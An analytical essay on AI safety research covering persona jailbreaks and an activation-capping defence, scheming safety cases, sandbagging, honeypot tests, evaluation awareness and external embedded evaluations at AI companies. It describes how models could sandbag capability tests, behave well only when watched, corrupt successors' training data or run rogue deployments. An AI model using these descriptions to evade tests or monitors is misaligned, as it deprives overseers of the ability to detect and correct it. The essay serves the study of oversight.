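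The most direct evidence on persona prompts comes from Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three open-weight models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the average internal activity for each. The roles differed most in how closely they resembled the default assistant. The researchers defined an "Assistant Axis" as the assistant's average activity minus the average across the roles. In two models, this direction was already associated with helpful human types such as therapists and consultants before assistant training, so the good persona seems to have roots in human writing as well.

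Lu and colleagues tried 1,100 combinations of persona and question on three models, using a jailbreak dataset they credit to Shah and colleagues. Between 65.3% and 88.5% of responses were harmful, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. Shah and colleagues had promised in 2023 to check whether later versions of the models they had attacked remained vulnerable, and Lu and colleagues ran a similar check on different models. The approach still worked on these models, though the rates aren't directly comparable with those of 2023 because the judge was different.

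The study also tried a defence called activation capping, which stops the model from moving too far from its assistant character:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activity at one layer of the network, v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the activity lies along that axis, and τ is the minimum allowed. The formula changes h only when ⟨h, v⟩ is below τ, by adding the shortfall along v. On the two models with reported results, capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence.

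Distance from the assistant is only part of the explanation, since "angel" and "demon" are about equally far from it and the demon gives more harmful answers. The defence is also incomplete, because even at the lowest of the three attack rates, a 60% cut would leave about a quarter of responses harmful. None of the three models was a frontier model. Capping also requires access to a model's internals, so a developer could add it to a model it hosts but could not stop people from removing it from a downloaded one.

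## Arguing from tests that a model will not scheme

A tester can see whether a jailbreak worked by reading the model's output. A scheming model would try to avoid leaving evidence, so tests for scheming are much harder to interpret. According to *A Science of Scheming*, Apollo Research's overview of its findings, a December 2024 paper that Shah co-authored reported that several leading models were capable of scheming in controlled tests when strongly nudged towards a goal.

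One clear case like that is enough to show that a model can scheme, but not that it tends to, because the nudge gives it a reason to scheme that it may rarely have in ordinary use. Researchers who run such tests generally accept this. *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, a Transformer article about criticism from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic defending a different stress test, on blackmail. He says his team always emphasized that it "doesn't represent normal usage".

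Even so, if a model can scheme, its developer can no longer offer the simplest reassurance, that the model is incapable of scheming. The safety-case report that Shah co-authored a month earlier sets out other arguments a developer might make.

### Splitting the risk into three

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm in a given setting. Balesni and colleagues sketched how a safety case might address scheming, which they define as misaligned, covert and strategic behavior. The definition covers any goals the model has a reason to hide. The model might hide them by cooperating while people are watching, and act on them when discovery is unlikely.

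The report expresses the risk as a product of three probabilities, which in simplified wording are:

P(harm from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(harm, if it will)

"Harm" here means any outcome that the safety case treats as unacceptable. One example in the paper is a model that secretly corrupts its successor's training data. This could happen before the model's release, so the case has to cover training, testing and use inside the company as well as release.

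Suppose a developer thinks there is a 0.5 probability that its model can scheme, a 0.1 probability that it will scheme if it can, and a 0.2 probability that it will do unacceptable harm if it schemes. The risk is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01. If the developer has no evidence about whether a model that can scheme will do so, the cautious value for the second probability is 1, and the risk rises to 0.1.

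These numbers are invented, and Balesni and colleagues warn that real estimates would very likely be miscalibrated, meaning they wouldn't match how often the events happen. The formula is more useful for showing where an argument could work, since a developer who could prove that any one of the three terms was tiny wouldn't need the other two. But one mistake can distort two terms at once. If the model hid its abilities from the testers, and the first and last terms were really 0.9 and 0.6, the risk would be 0.054, more than five times the original estimate.

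### Arguing that the model is not able

The scheming inability argument is meant to show that P(can scheme) is low. Shah and his Apollo colleagues Alex Meinke and Jérémy Scheurer contributed to the thinking behind it. Under the report's definition, a model can scheme if, given a goal and a strong incentive, it can work out that someone with opposing goals oversees it, and then choose and carry out a suitable response. It might comply while waiting for an opportunity, evade or disable the oversight, or try to change the overseers' goals.

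The developer needs evidence that the model fails well-designed tests of this reasoning, even when testers do all they can to elicit it. The tests should also distinguish reasoning that is readable in the model's output from reasoning that the model disguises or keeps entirely internal, since the readable kind is much easier to catch. The argument also assumes that a model unable to reason this way can't cause the same kinds of harm. That could be false if, for example, a malicious insider fine-tuned a model to plant vulnerabilities in code, because the model would carry out a plan it couldn't have devised itself.

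Balesni and colleagues already believed in 2024 that leading models were close to such reasoning, so this argument was unlikely to hold for long with the most advanced systems. It may hold longer in restricted settings, such as a deployment where the model cannot write out intermediate steps.

The harm inability argument addresses P(harm, if it will). The developer grants that the model might scheme, but argues that it is too weak to do unacceptable damage even if nobody tries to stop it. The evidence is that the model fails tests of abilities such as hacking, sabotage and self-replication. Some of these tests already exist because of worries about misuse, but the authors add abilities that misuse testing usually leaves out, including skewing the results of safety research and persuading powerful people to take extreme actions. The tests have to cover every relevant ability, and testers again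 have to bring out the model's best performance.

Both arguments fail in the report's worked example, a hypothetical agent inside an AI company that prepares training data for other models. It can do six to eight hours of a research engineer's work by itself, a level the authors expected by early 2026. The agent does well on tests of visible scheming, and people don't always read its reasoning, so the scheming inability argument fails. When testers tell it to doctor the data so that a future model will send payments to a wallet it controls, it succeeds about half the time, so the harm inability argument fails too. The developer then needs a control argument, which holds that monitoring and restrictions around the model would prevent unacceptable harm even if the model tried to cause it.

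### How a capability test works, and how a model could spoil it

Inability arguments usually depend on capability evaluations, which Balesni and colleagues break down into four steps:

1. Testers work out which abilities a dangerous act would require and how those abilities depend on one another.
2. They design tasks that measure each ability.
3. They run the tasks and estimate the probability that the model can do each one.
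4. They combine the estimates into an overall probability that the model is capable of the act.

Evaluators seldom spell out every step, and they can make honest mistakes at any point, such as overlooking an ability or setting tasks that are little like real work.

Sandbagging, in which the model underperforms on purpose, invalidates the third step. The testers record that the model lacks an ability it has, and the fourth step includes that error in the total. Adding more tasks doesn't help if the model deliberately fails those too.

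A developer could try to show that the model is incapable of sandbagging. The authors rule out this argument in tests of whether the model can scheme, because sandbagging itself takes scheming reasoning and the argument would be circular. A developer could also monitor the model's reasoning for any intention to underperform, but this works only while the model has to reason in text that its monitors can understand.

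The main proposal for preventing sandbagging is to fine-tune the model on examples of excellent performance. Testers train it on a random half of the tasks and test it on the other half, where feigning incompetence should then be very hard. This assumes that the model can't resist the training and that the examples are at least as good as its own best work. The examples must also suit the model's strengths. If they solve physics problems by exact derivation, but the model is better at writing simulations, the training will steer it away from its best method and the testers will underestimate it.

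The authors also suggest testing models at regular intervals as general capability grows. A larger model that suddenly did worse than a smaller one on a dangerous task would deserve investigation.

### Arguing that the model is not inclined

The middle term of the formula, P(will scheme, if it can), is the model's propensity to scheme. The report calls one way of arguing that this is low "alignment via evaluation". Testers place the model in "honeypots", staged situations that would strongly tempt a misaligned model to reveal itself, such as an apparent chance to copy itself to an outside server. If the model consistently declines, that is evidence that the propensity is low, provided that the honeypots are varied enough and nobody later modifies the model in a way that makes scheming more likely. The developer also needs accurate monitoring to show that the model isn't faking good behaviour.

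Balesni and colleagues point out that a scheming model might pass a honeypot test even if it believes the opportunity is real. It might judge the opportunity too risky, or it might take good opportunities only rarely, say one time in 10,000. A model that acted this rarely would have about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 honeypots. If a million similar opportunities came up after release, it would take about 100 of them.

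In the report's worked example, the imaginary agent acts safely and honestly in 99.9% of 1,000 honeypots, and the developer counts this as support for the safety case. That reading is generous, because the agent still acted badly once, and the 999 good results would be little reassurance if it had been trying to disable its oversight.

Alignment via training relies on evidence about how the developer made the model. Researchers would look for features of training that produce warning signs of scheming, and the developer would then train without those features. One possible warning sign is reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the scoring to earn reward without doing the task properly. For this to work, researchers must have checked most of the features that could matter, and an absence of warning signs must mean that scheming is unlikely. Their experimental findings must also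 apply to the real training process.

The authors gave both alignment arguments only a supporting role, because there was little agreement on how to make a strong one or whether anyone could. So a cautious reader should trust the 0.1 less than any other number in the invented calculation. More generally, the authors conceded that nobody had yet confidently satisfied many of the assumptions behind their arguments. *Toward Safety Cases For AI Scheming*, the post that announced the report, called it a small step and said it lacked details that a strong safety case would need.

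### Inability arguments since 2024

Google DeepMind made such an argument in 2025, in a scheming inability case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026), DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need both situational awareness (an understanding of itself and its circumstances) and stealth on a par with the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. It then used tests on stand-in tasks to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

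The six reviewers praised the clarity of the argument but doubted that severe harm requires so much stealth. DeepMind had argued that it does because ordinary oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company. The reviewers found this analogy intuitive but thought it had little evidence behind it. They offered two counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million.

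The Knight Capital and CrowdStrike incidents were both accidents, so nobody was hiding their intentions, and Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion financial threshold for severe harm. But the CrowdStrike case shows that a single change can cause severe harm if it gets past ordinary checks. A misaligned model with access to a system like that might need to deceive its overseers only once.

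Barrett and colleagues also objected that DeepMind hadn't said what would make the case invalid. This is a serious gap because the case relies on the model lacking certain abilities, including situational awareness, which developers are working to increase because it makes a product more useful.

Inability arguments have become harder to make for the newest models. In December 2025, Apollo Research judged that GPT-5.2 was unlikely to be capable of causing catastrophic harm through scheming. Two months later, GPT-5.3-Codex achieved near-perfect scores on Apollo's tests of sabotaging AI research and did better than the human baselines. In its published summaries for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, from April and July 2026, Apollo reported only that it found no evidence of substantially higher risk than with the models it used for comparison. That is a weaker assurance, because it is only as good as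 the argument that those other models are safe.

METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the first half of 2026. It concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge (*Progress Report*, 2026).

In practice, arguments that a model will not scheme still rely largely on its limited ability. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also claims that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, citing its training processes, its alignment tests and its experience with earlier models.

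Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, much more than because of safeguards or alignment training. They thought Anthropic's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, so they gave Anthropic little credit for the middle term of the 2024 formula. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review, but METR says that no redactions were made and that the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

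### Evaluation awareness and Apollo's four claims

Evidence about propensity is hard to collect partly because models can recognise that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. A model that recognises a honeypot may behave well for that reason alone. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a joint work by Apollo and OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. They also found that this general kind of reasoning increased in OpenAI's o3 and later models during training meant to improve capabilities.

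Apollo Research has encountered this problem repeatedly. In September 2025, it found sandbagging and strong evaluation awareness in a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. It later declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Evaluation awareness was one of the reasons, according to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, a forum comment by Ivanov that quotes the document Anthropic published with the model. In May 2026, Apollo reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed.

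Apollo said in May 2026 that evaluations cannot predict what the next generation of models will do. This is compatible with the 2024 report, because a safety case covers a particular system in a particular setting, and a new model needs a new case. But it weakens arguments that rely on the good behaviour of earlier models, as one part of Anthropic's argument does. Apollo also says that reinforcement learning on longer tasks may push models towards subtle deception and rule-breaking, and it is studying whether misalignment gets worse with such training. It expects misalignment to become harder to detect, mainly because models will be more situationally aware. It still runs evaluations, partly to generate hypotheses about what current training methods do.

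By September Apollo Research was also arguing that outsiders test models too late. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of a misaligned model that tries to corrupt its successor while its developer is using it internally, long before release, so that a test of the finished version would come after the damage. Apollo proposes that outside evaluators work inside the developer's company with the same access as employees.

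Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), from October, sets out what those evaluators should check. Apollo narrowed its focus to "subversion", meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own or its successors' alignment and control, and listed four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
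2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming suggest that it has no propensity for subversion.
3. It never attempted subversion while in use inside the company.
4. Its overseers would detect any subversive reasoning.

None of these is an inability claim. The claims about training and evaluations closely resemble the two alignment arguments that Balesni and colleagues had thought too weak to stand alone. Apollo adds a record of what the model did in real use, and makes readable reasoning a requirement in its own right. This is a sensible adjustment now that leading models can scheme, but it puts the most weight on the kind of evidence that evaluation awareness damages. (The post appeared under the company's name, and it is no guide to Shah's own views.)

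Apollo Research announced on 16 November, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), that six of its staff would spend four months inside OpenAI examining all four areas. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published the same day, names METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the other participants. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the publishing terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any redactions affect what readers can judge.

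Within three weeks the two organisations were disagreeing about access. Meinke, now Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls that a mischaracterisation. If Meinke is right, the pilot can test part of the claim about training incentives and very little of the other three claims.
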